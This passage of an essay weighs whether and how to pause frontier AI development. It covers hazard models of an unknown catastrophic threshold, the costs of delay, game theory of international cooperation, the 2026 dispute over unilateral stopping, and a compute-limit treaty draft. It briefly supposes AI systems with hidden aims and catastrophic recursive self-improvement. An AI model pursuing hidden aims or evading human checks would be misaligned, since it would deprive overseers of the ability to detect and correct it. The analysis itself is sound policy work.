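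The rule considers only the next small step, so it can mislead when the hazard is falling. At 4, the person with the power law should refuse a small step judged on its own. But continuing to about 6.4 would break even, and going further would bring a gain, because the later steps are safer. A falling hazard can therefore seem to justify rushing through the dangerous range, even with a 37% chance of catastrophe on the way to 6.4.

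That dash looks attractive only because the assumed loss is so small. If a catastrophe would destroy as much value as a thousand units of capability add, a small step is worth taking only when the hazard is below 0.001. Under the uniform prior, people should then stop at once, and under the power law, a small step is worth taking only beyond a capability of 1,000. The choice of prior matters much less when the potential loss is large enough.

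### What a safe record shows about AI

People who defend continuing often say that AI has done no catastrophic harm so far. This is some evidence that no critical level exists, but the next step can become more dangerous even as that evidence grows. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that there is no critical level and spreads the other 80% evenly from 0 to 10. At the start the hazard is 0.08 per unit. If AI reaches 9 safely, this person should be 71% confident that there is no critical level, yet the hazard has risen to 0.29. It rises because reaching 9 safely rules out every lower level, so if a critical level exists, it must lie between 9 and 10.

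The power law is also less comforting than it looks, because AI's abilities tend to grow by doubling. The hazard falls per unit of capability, but each doubling has the same chance of passing T, however many earlier doublings were safe. That chance is 50% if α is 1 and about 7% if α is 0.1. If capability doubles every year, the yearly risk stays the same.

The right prior for AI depends on which danger we have in mind. Someone who fears full recursive self-improvement (RSI) places the threshold somewhere near the point where AI can do all the research. On that view, the hazard was low for years and rises as automation nears completion, so the uneventful years since the 2023 letter give little reassurance. Someone who thinks disaster could have come at any scale has more reason to be reassured by those years.

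The economist Murray Kemp studied a similar problem in *How to Eat a Cake of Unknown Size* (1976), which considers someone who lives off a cake without knowing how much is left. Each bite that leaves some cake shows that the cake was bigger than the eater knew. The eater has to keep eating and can choose only how fast, whereas a society that can live with the AI it already has can also choose to stop developing more.

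Climate policy is a closer parallel. In *Watch Your Step* (2014), Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger modelled a policymaker who does not know what temperature will tip the climate into a worse state, but learns that temperatures already reached are safe. In their simulations, possible tipping points raised the best carbon tax and lowered peak warming by up to half a degree. The best policy limited warming more strictly but did not end emissions immediately. In their model, tipping makes climate change worse but leaves an economy that can respond, so the loss is far smaller than the one in the severity premise.

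### When speed makes no difference

The chance of passing T on the way from one capability, c₁, to a higher one, c₂, is:

[F(c₂) − F(c₁)] / [1 − F(c₁)]

This formula does not include time, so under the uniform prior, going from 5 to 7 carries a 40% risk whether it takes one year or ten. If T is fixed and people learn nothing on the way, slowing down changes only the date of the catastrophe, as Häggström says. A car 100 metres from the edge of a cliff reaches it in 4 seconds at 90 km/h, 4.2 seconds at 85 and 7.2 seconds at 50.

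Slowing development can add risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) separates two kinds of hazard. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model and depends on how far capability moves. State hazard comes from running existing models and builds up every month. Slower development leaves the total step hazard unchanged and adds months of state hazard. During a pause, state hazard continues to build up even though there is no new step hazard.

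But speed matters a great deal to a driver who can see a little way ahead. With a second to react and firm braking on a dry road, a car needs about 70 metres to stop from 90 km/h, 63 from 85 and 28 from 50. A driver who can see 30 metres ahead can therefore stop in time at 50 km/h but not at 85. *Stop AI Now* makes the same allowance when it says people can't see far enough ahead to stop "unless we're going very slow". Häggström's conclusion depends on the strictest form of the blindness premise, in which the driver can see almost nothing through the fog. The fog is thinner for hacking, where tests work fairly well, but it may be just as thick for hidden aims.

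Better safeguards would also help, by making it less harmful to pass the level. Both can go into the model. Let d be the chance that people detect the level in time to stop, and u the chance that passing it leads to catastrophe despite the safeguards. The hazard that matters is then:

h(c) × (1 − d) × u

If h is 0.2, d is 50% and u is 50%, this is 0.05, a quarter of the original hazard. Slowing down doesn't change h, but it can raise d or lower u. In the full title of his April talk, *The fog is thick*, Häggström adds that the precipice may be near and that "we are ill-prepared". People can become better prepared if they have more time and use it well.

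### How much safety a delay might buy

Gan's model gives a rough idea of the possible gain. It uses an example from the AI Futures Project in which AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to surpassing top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. The group also judges that a system of outside risk assessment would cut this chance to about 40%. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause at the start and sets the productivity of safety research to match the 40% figure. On these assumptions, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

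A short pause is worth taking when the benefit of what people learn exceeds the danger of standing still. Gan writes the value of a month as:

m × A − w

Here m is the safety knowledge that a month of research adds, A is the total hazard still ahead and w is the monthly hazard of running the present models. At the start, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so a month of pause saves about 0.117 of total hazard. (A total hazard of H means a catastrophe with probability 1 − e^(−H), so 1.386 corresponds to 75%.)

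Under this formula, if each of Häggström's delays were a single pause at the start, 84 days would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 67%, 360 days would lower it to 40%, and 540 days to 28%. Spread over six generations, the same delays would do less, because in the model delay in later months lowers the risk less. Anthropic's 14 days are therefore better than nothing, though Häggström is right that they are small. The periods Amodei recommends for law could make a large difference.

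All these figures depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If it were half as productive as Gan assumes, a 12-month pause would leave a 57% chance of catastrophe. If it achieved nothing, the pause would raise the chance slightly, to about 76%. The other inputs are judgements too, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report far lower risk estimates, with medians of 5 to 10%.

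In the model, a pause with ordinary safety research adds more risk than it removes if it starts after about month 16 of the 18, because the newest AI models are already dangerous to run and little hazard is left to prevent. This result depends on the assumption that the danger ends once AI surpasses the experts. If the danger continued, a late pause would prevent more hazard and be worth more. In either case, the newest models would still be dangerous to run during a late pause, which is a reason to consider switching them off as well.

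A weakness of pausing early, which Amodei noted in 2023, is that researchers may learn little of use from weak models. Gan tests this by assuming that safety research triples in productivity as models improve and that half of the early knowledge becomes useless. The best time to start a one-year pause then moves from the beginning to month 9, but waiting until then only lowers the remaining risk from 30% to 27%. In Gan's scenario, someone unsure whether it is too early to pause would therefore lose little by pausing at once.

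### Learning by doing and by waiting

People can also use extra time to learn whether to go on at all. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting, as effects that were hidden at first appear over time. Scaling up is irreversible, and waiting postpones the benefits. The company may also care too little about harm to others.

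An adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's level at each date that moves with the evidence, provably gives the best guarantee against the worst case. The guarantee holds however the company learns, and for many ways its interests might differ from society's. A company that goes slower than the cap doesn't weaken the guarantee, because holding back now keeps open the option of halting later if bad news arrives. Among policies with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway.

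This is a good argument for slowing down when evidence arrives before the disaster. It does in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, where the harm from a bad technology grows smoothly with its level, so a company can learn from moderate harm and stop. But if the catastrophe happens at an unseen critical level, a company may learn where that level is only by causing the catastrophe. The case for a speed limit then depends on what people can learn by waiting, or from tests that stay safely below the level.

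### Precautionary principles

Some writers reject ordinary cost-benefit analysis when the worst outcome is ruin. Nassim Nicholas Taleb and colleagues, in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), reserve strict precaution for harm that is irreversible and can spread through a whole system. They argue that small risks of ruin add up when people keep taking them. If each new model had a 1% chance of ending civilisation, 300 models would together have about a 95% chance.

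If the severity premise is true, AI is the kind of technology they have in mind. But a halt has risks of ruin too. McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that superintelligence could reduce most other dangers, such as engineered diseases, so delaying it leaves people exposed to them for longer. If those dangers had a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, 3,000 years without superintelligence would also bring a 95% chance of ruin, unless people found another way to reduce them. The risk builds slowly enough to leave plenty of time for a long pause, but it means a ban on all risks of ruin cannot by itself settle whether to halt for good.

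The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a general version of this objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that a principle that forbids any course with a serious risk forbids every course, including doing nothing, because each has some risk. He accepted a narrower principle for preventing catastrophes, as long as people also count what the precautions cost and what new risks they create.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) gives four conditions under which it is reasonable to choose the course with the least bad worst case. People must lack reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains beyond what the cautious course guarantees, the other courses must have unacceptable worst cases, and the threat must be realistic. The blindness and severity premises satisfy the first and third conditions. The second is much harder to meet, because people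 with incurable diseases care a great deal about what AI might bring. Gardiner's principle therefore supports a halt limited to full RSI better than a halt to all frontier AI.

### The price of delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that comparing AI to Russian roulette leaves out the harm of not playing. He prefers the comparison to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. If it could prevent all of them, Häggström's 84 days would mean about 14 million preventable deaths. Häggström, however, would normally be delighted to have three extra months to live. Whether the time before superintelligence is good or bad depends on what one expects to come after it.

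Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people now alive have 40 more years on average, and that with superintelligence they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that everyone dies at the launch, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would be 33%.

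The 97% figure is calculated correctly, but it is a poor guide to how much risk people should accept. The calculation ranks a 3% chance of living 1,400 years slightly above a certain 40 years, and few people would agree. It also counts only lifespans, not what would be lost if there were no future generations. Bostrom adds some of the missing considerations in later versions of the model. For instance, caring less about the distant future favours waiting longer, unless life after superintelligence would be much better than life now.

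When Bostrom lets safety research reduce the risk over time in his model, the best delay is usually under ten years, and zero in many cases where the risk is low to begin with. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because a short wait is enough, and very slow progress does too because waiting achieves little. Never launching is best only if the risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström described the position in Bostrom's paper as abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom does recommend a brief pause late in development, before full deployment. This assumes that people can still stop at that point, which contradicts the blindness premise.

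Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) treats lost economic growth as the downside of delay. In Bostrom's summary, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and the answer is very sensitive to how quickly extra income loses its value to people. For example, suppose life today is worth 100 units and each doubling of income carries a 5% risk of extinction. If every doubling adds 8 units, the planner should accept seven of them, with a total risk of 30%. If the first adds 8 units and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the planner should stop after the first. Jones also found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI lowers death rates, because the value of longer life falls more slowly than the value of extra income.

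The harm from a delay would also be uneven, and much of it would fall on people not yet born. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) works out how a one-year pause in all science would affect survival. Nobody is worse off until the date when the missing research would have reached patients. People alive on that date are worse off for the rest of their lives, and those born later live their whole lives with medicine that is part of a year behind.

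### Whether future people count

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only people alive now. He said in a LessWrong discussion of the paper that he would not endorse this view all things considered, but that it might be one component of a more plausible view. The choice matters a great deal, as a worked example shows.

Suppose that launching superintelligence today would carry a 10% risk of extinction, and that safety research reduces this risk by 20% a year. Waiting a year would then remove about 2 percentage points of risk. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival would compare that with the risk of extinction from other causes, say 0.2% a year. On that comparison, waiting is clearly better for a little over ten years, until the risk from AI has fallen to about 1% and another year of research would remove only about 0.2 percentage points.

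A person who cares only about people now alive would compare the same 2 points with the chance that those people die before the launch. They have 40 years of life left on average, so that chance is about 2.5% a year. Waiting therefore loses slightly more than it gains, and this person would launch at once. Both accept the same facts about AI and differ only about whose lives count.

For anyone who gives future people much weight, the loss L in the hazard model becomes so large that ordinary benefits hardly matter, and the choice becomes a comparison of extinction risks. Under McAleese's condition, delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all the others, and to increase it otherwise. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that even on such a comparison, a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. It adds that selfish decision-makers,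 who value their own survival, should accept even riskier gambles. If so, the people who decide when to launch may want to do so sooner than humanity should.

Giving weight to future people supports a long pause much more strongly than a permanent halt. If humanity could last for millions of years, a delay of a few decades matters little compared with a safer launch of superintelligence, and Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile for this reason. A permanent halt, however, would give up whatever those future people could have gained from superintelligence. To justify it, one would have to believe that the danger will stay high however long researchers work on it, or that people can flourish and protect themselves from other catastrophes without superintelligence.

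## Whether stopping works when others go on

Even if a threshold argument is right about the danger, one company's halt may not prevent it. Suppose the company's nearest rival is six months behind and keeps going. If the company stops and nothing else changes, somebody still reaches the critical level about six months later. The delay may be useful, but it doesn't prevent the catastrophe. An argument addressed to one developer therefore needs a more demanding remedy premise. It must establish that this developer's halt would change whether anyone reaches the critical level, for instance by persuading others to stop, or at least how well prepared people are when someone does.

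### How an unknown threshold undermines cooperation

Whether others would join a halt depends partly on how much they know about the threshold. The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem for climate change in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*. Climate negotiations usually resemble a prisoners' dilemma, in which all countries would gain if they all cut emissions, but each does better by not cutting, whatever the others do. A known catastrophic threshold can turn this into a coordination game. In such a case, Barrett wrote, "nature herself enforces an agreement", because each country wants to do its part as long as it expects the others to do theirs.

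In a simple example, ten countries can each contribute up to 20 units of restraint, and each unit lowers the contributor's payoff by 1. If the total is below a threshold, every country loses 20.

Suppose everyone knows the threshold is 100 units. If nine countries contribute 10 units each, the tenth can avoid losing 20 by contributing 10, so it does. If the others contribute nothing, it cannot reach 100 alone, so it contributes nothing either. Both outcomes are stable, and a treaty only has to make the countries expect the one in which they all contribute.

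Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150. Within that range, each unit contributed lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction is worth only 0.2 units to the country that contributes, so the country keeps its unit, even though the reduction is worth 2 units to all ten countries together. If every country contributed 15 units, they would all be safe, and each would be 5 units better off than if nobody contributed. But any one of them could then save 15 units by contributing nothing, and the resulting 15% risk of catastrophe would give it an expected loss of only 3 units.

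Let R be the width of the range, L each country's loss and c the cost of a unit. An extra unit is worth its cost to a country when L/R > c, so cooperation can hold only if R is less than L/c, which is 20 here. The countries could cooperate if they knew the threshold was between 95 and 105, but not if it could be anywhere from 50 to 150.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this reasoning on groups of ten people playing for real money. Players could pay into a common pool, and everyone in the group lost money if the pool fell short of a threshold. Each player proposed a target for the group and announced a non-binding pledge before deciding what to pay. In some groups the threshold was 150 tokens. In others it could be anywhere from 100 to 200, and the players had to pay before they learned where it was.

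The vast majority of groups that knew the threshold avoided the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when the position of the threshold was uncertain. In that case, players pledged less than they had proposed and then paid less than they had pledged.

Two years later, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the amount of uncertainty about the threshold. Their theory predicted that groups would succeed when uncertainty was below a certain level and fail when it was above it, and behaviour did change sharply around that level. Slightly better knowledge can therefore make a large difference near that level and almost none far from it. According to the news organisation Climate Central, Barrett thought uncertainty about the climate threshold would have to fall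 almost to zero for collective action to succeed, which the science will never allow.

The blindness premise makes stopping more urgent but weakens each developer's reason to stop, which is a problem for supporters of a halt. A related experiment found that cooperation suffered most when players did not know even the probabilities, and nobody knows the probabilities for AI. Still, people who face an uncertain threshold may contribute more than people who face none, so a warning can help even if it isn't sufficient. Groups also did better when members showed early that they were willing to contribute and to share the burden fairly.

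### How far the result applies to AI

The players in these experiments risked a few euros, while under the severity premise a catastrophe would kill or disempower the people who caused it. In the example, raising the loss from 20 to 2,000 moves the dividing line from a width of 20 to 2,000. Cooperation would then easily survive a range of 50 to 150. So a government that fully accepted the severity premise would have a selfish reason to hold back even without knowing where the threshold was. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, likewise argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries.

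However, governments may not accept the premise. A leader who sees only a 1% chance that the danger exists at all would treat a loss of 2,000 as an expected loss of 20, which brings back the original dilemma. A country that fears losing a military advantage, or a company that fears losing its market, also has more to lose from restraint. Whether AI is a prisoners' dilemma therefore depends on what the people in charge believe, and evidence about the danger can change whether it is one, even if that evidence does not show where the threshold is.

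In the experiments, contributions added up, so a generous player could make up for one who gave little. AI also makes cooperation harder because a single developer that passes the critical level may be enough to cause the catastrophe, however careful the rest are. If each of five developers independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is only 59%. With ten developers, it is 35%. A developer's restraint therefore reduces the risk much more if everyone else stops than if anyone goes on.

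### The dispute over stopping unilaterally

In the autumn of 2026, people who mostly agreed about the danger disagreed about what a careful company should do if its rivals refuse to stop. The blogger Scott Alexander started the argument on 31 October with *Against SURA* (2026), which coined the acronym for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He used it for the view that careful companies and countries must stop whatever their rivals do, and that their employees should resign, with no plan for what happens if the race continues.

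Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a global pause, ideally lasting decades. In his backup, Plan C, the companies that take alignment seriously would build as long a lead as they could and then pause together. During the pause they would "burn the lead" on alignment research with AIs on the brink of superintelligence, then release a system they hoped was aligned just before less careful companies overtook them. He admits that this is dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better plan for a world without a global pause.

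He objects that SURA gives up Plan C for little or no increase in the chance of Plan A. If the careful companies stop or lose their best staff, the lead passes to companies that would not use it for safety. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker agrees, arguing in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026) that precautions are expensive and that a company can take them only with a lead over its rivals. If the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take greater risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, so he has less reason than Alexander to want any halt now.

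How good this objection is depends on three probabilities of catastrophe: c if a careful company builds superintelligence first, r if a reckless one does, and g if there is a global pause. Suppose that a careful company's halt brings about a global pause with probability p and otherwise hands the lead to a reckless company. Suppose also that there will be no global pause if it carries on. Stopping then lowers the risk when:

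p > (r − c) / (r − g)

| View of the danger | Careful company first (c) | Reckless company first (r) | Global pause (g) | Smallest p that justifies stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful companies will probably succeed | 10% | 40% | 5% | 86% |
| Careful companies have an even chance | 50% | 70% | 20% | 40% |
| Almost everyone will fail | 90% | 95% | 20% | 7% |

These figures are illustrative, but they show why people who share Alexander's goals can reject his advice. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless under race conditions gives up little by letting a reckless company win, so even a small chance of a global pause is enough to justify stopping. But someone who trusts the careful companies would need to be almost sure that others will follow.

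Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, answered two days later in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026). He starts from the premise that people helping to build something that might kill everyone bear the burden of proof and need a very good reason to continue. He agrees that a global pause will probably not happen and that many of the good outcomes would come through Plan C, which he calls Alexander's strongest point. But he denies that helping one plan must hurt the other. He thinks many of the disputed actions help both, and that a modest amount of unilateral stopping probably improves even Plan C's chances, though he is unsure of this.

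Mowshowitz also thinks that people who resign and raise the alarm are clearly effective. For example, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew a lot of attention, though Amodei might well have published his call for pacing without it.

The table assumes that a company which stops can never start again. Irving rejects that assumption and accuses Alexander of attacking a weak version of the proposal. In the pause Irving defends, a company resumes training if its rivals do not follow. Suppose a failed attempt would use up some of the company's lead and raise the risk from 50% to 52%, rather than to 70%. In the middle row of the table, the smallest p that justifies the attempt then falls from 40% to about 6%. A limited pause can therefore be worth trying even when it is unlikely to work.

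A conditional pause would be difficult to carry out, though, because the company would have to decide whether its rivals were really pausing, and Irving notes that companies rarely act on such ambiguous evidence. He therefore thinks that getting companies to agree to a conditional pause may be no easier than getting one to pause unconditionally. A company that expects to resume might also send a less convincing signal than one that gives up its lead for good.

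The pause that Lifland and his colleagues want would work similarly for countries. It would gain time and show China that the United States was serious about a deal. If China proved determined to race anyway, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

### Whether anyone can trust Plan C

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the plan that Alexander wants to protect. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he compares it with the openly nationalist case for winning the AI race. The tone is very different, but he thinks the two plans amount to the same thing, since in both the good side builds the dangerous technology first because it trusts itself.

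Buterin supports this with an idea from Alexander's own earlier writing, that logical argument is an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, while violence is symmetric because it works equally well for everyone. Buterin holds that racing ahead is symmetric too, because anyone who feels sure they are the good side can use the same reasoning. If two companies each believe that the other is reckless, both speed up, and neither gains the lead that the plan requires.

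Alexander replied that he also prefers bargains that benefit everyone, which is why a mutual pause is his first choice. He rejects unilateral surrender after bargaining has failed. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his comparisons, in which he would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil, or ask a country to scrap all its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Pace answers with the analogy of a company that works on safety until a rival starts building a doomsday device, and then builds one too because its own staff are more upstanding.

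Each comparison assumes an answer to the question in the table. Ukraine can win a war and survive, so it matters who wins, whereas a doomsday device kills everyone no matter who owns it. Alexander's comparisons fit better if a careful company's superintelligence is much less likely to cause a catastrophe than a reckless company's, and Pace's fit better if it is nearly as dangerous.

*Stop AI Now* objects to stopping late because people would have to know where the critical level is, and the same objection applies to Plan C. If the careful companies stop too early, they use up their lead studying weaker AIs while their rivals catch up. If they stop too late, they pass the critical level themselves. Suppose they have a six-month lead and aim to stop three months short of the level. If it is four months closer than they think, they will pass it before they stop. Someone who supports a halt because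 nobody can see the level coming should therefore distrust Plan C as well. Companies would also have to keep their promise to pause when they had the most to lose by doing so, and Anthropic has already dropped one such promise.

Buterin would rather spread control than rely on one company's judgement. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he wants open access to models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight. Open access reduces the danger that one group will dominate everyone, but it makes a halt harder because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

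### A treaty and its moving line

A treaty could solve the problem of one developer stopping while others go on by making everyone stop together. Lifland and his colleagues think getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so they think an international agreement will probably be necessary.

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. It is a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, well below Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and monitor runs above 10²². Countries would have to register clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common type of AI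 chip. People could keep using existing models.

Scher and colleagues set these limits conservatively because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would need, and if a limit proved too high, there might be no chance to correct it. They thus accept the blindness premise, and their draft replaces the unknown critical level with a limit that everyone can know. But the ban would also cover many systems that are probably harmless.

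A known line does not restore the incentive that a known threshold provides, because a country that trains slightly above the line will probably come to no harm. The treaty itself has to provide the incentive. In the example of the ten countries with a threshold between 50 and 150, suppose that each agrees to contribute 15 units and that all will stop contributing if they catch a country cheating. A country that contributes nothing saves 15. It loses 20 if the others catch it, because the catastrophe is then certain, and an expected 3 if they do not. Cheating leaves it worse off on average once the chance of being caught is above 12/17, or about 71%. Good verification can therefore partly replace knowledge of the threshold.

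The limit also has to fall over time, because AI researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed falls by two-thirds every year, a limit that stays at 10²⁴ operations will allow more capable models each year.

| Years after signing | How many times too loose a fixed limit is | Limit that would keep the original standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10²⁴ |
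| 1 | 3 | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 9 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 27 | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 4 | 81 | 1.2 × 10²² |

After four years the fixed limit is 81 times too loose (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). A few months later, a developer could reach the original standard with a run of fewer than 10²² operations, which the treaty would not monitor.

Lowering the limit every year would keep the standard constant, but the forbidden runs would become easier to hide. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes a thousand chips about a month. A run of 1.2 × 10²² operations takes 16 chips about three weeks, and a cluster of that size would not have to be registered.

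For this reason the draft also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. If the ban slowed the yearly gain from threefold to 1.3-fold, after four years the limit would be too loose by a factor of less than three. But inspectors can count chips more easily than they can detect banned research, and the research ban would restrict scientists far more than a ban on large training runs. Scher and colleagues believed that their agreement would have been technically sufficient if countries had adopted it in 2025. They granted that later advances could weaken it and that the political will did not yet exist.

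At the end of 2026, governments are still far from such a treaty. In September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, which also reported who had not signed. In a September article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals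 Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin expected competing incentives to make a slowdown unlikely. Companies that try to coordinate also face a legal risk. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, according to the Associated Press. Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies can discuss safety.
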